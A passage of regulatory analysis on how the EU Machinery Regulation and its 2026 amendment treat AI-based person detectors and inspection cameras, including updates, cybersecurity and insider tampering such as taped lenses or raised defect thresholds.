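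The regulation may or may not count a network as self-evolving if it was trained in the developer's laboratory and then frozen. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the definition depends on a system's capabilities and not on when it learned. This reading fits the concern about data and opacity, which also applies to frozen networks. But Intertek sells AI assurance services and would gain from a wide definition. Read literally, the exemption for software "incapable of learning" can also cover a frozen model.

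Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the editorial group still had not agreed on its chapter about AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding. A company planning to sell a frozen person detector in early 2027 would be prudent to arrange an outside assessment.

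Updates raise an issue similar to the one the FDA's change plans address. The maker's risk assessment has to cover software changes foreseen when the machine goes on sale. A factory has to carry out a new conformity assessment if it later makes an unplanned change that creates a hazard or raises a risk and so requires significant new protective measures. Retraining a person detector on local images could make a new assessment necessary.

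### The 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, a vision system that detects people near a machine was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap. The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

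Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises moving machinery out of the AI Act for leaving workers in a "two-year limbo". Most of that delay would have happened anyway, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The general safety requirements for machines apply in the meantime, and makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance once those standards exist.

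Most inspection cameras fall outside these rules. Under the European Union amendment, quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. A camera that checks refrigerator doors for scratches is clearly exempt. One that checks brake discs for cracks is a harder case, because its purpose concerns safety but it is not part of the disc. Customer contracts and industry standards will probably continue to matter more than AI law for inspection cameras.

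### Tampering by people inside the factory

Safety engineers have long expected workers to defeat protective devices that slow them down, so the Machinery Regulation requires devices that are "not easy to by-pass". The easiest way to bypass a camera may be to tape over its lens. A device that monitors a reference pattern stops the machine when the tape hides the pattern, but a person detector detects nobody in the black image and lets the machine run, unless separate software checks that the camera still has a view of the floor.

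The regulation also adds requirements against the corruption of safety software, and its introductory text refers to "malicious third parties". In January 2026, industry groups called for a postponement because the requirements were unclear and the relevant standards were not expected until late in the year (CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026)). The amendments adopted by late July did not include a postponement. According to IBF Solutions, a group of machinery experts endorsed the official guidance on corruption on 5 November. This left makers about 11 weeks to use it.

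In inspection, the more likely insider is someone under pressure to ship more parts. On the line with a threshold of 14.7, raising the threshold by one point would save about 70 good parts a day and let through about one more defective part. The saving appears in that day's figures, but the defective part may not lead to a complaint until months later, if at all.

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would address part of this by requiring effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model's configuration, as well as access controls and an audit trail for test data, and separation between the staff who train a model and those who have seen its test set. Outside medicines, a factory can back up its log of setting changes by having someone from another department put known defective parts on the line unannounced. Those parts would reveal a raised threshold or a disabled pusher, but not a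 supplier's marking designed to hide defects, because the factory's own reference parts would not carry it. Neither the draft annex nor the machinery rules require testing for such a marking.
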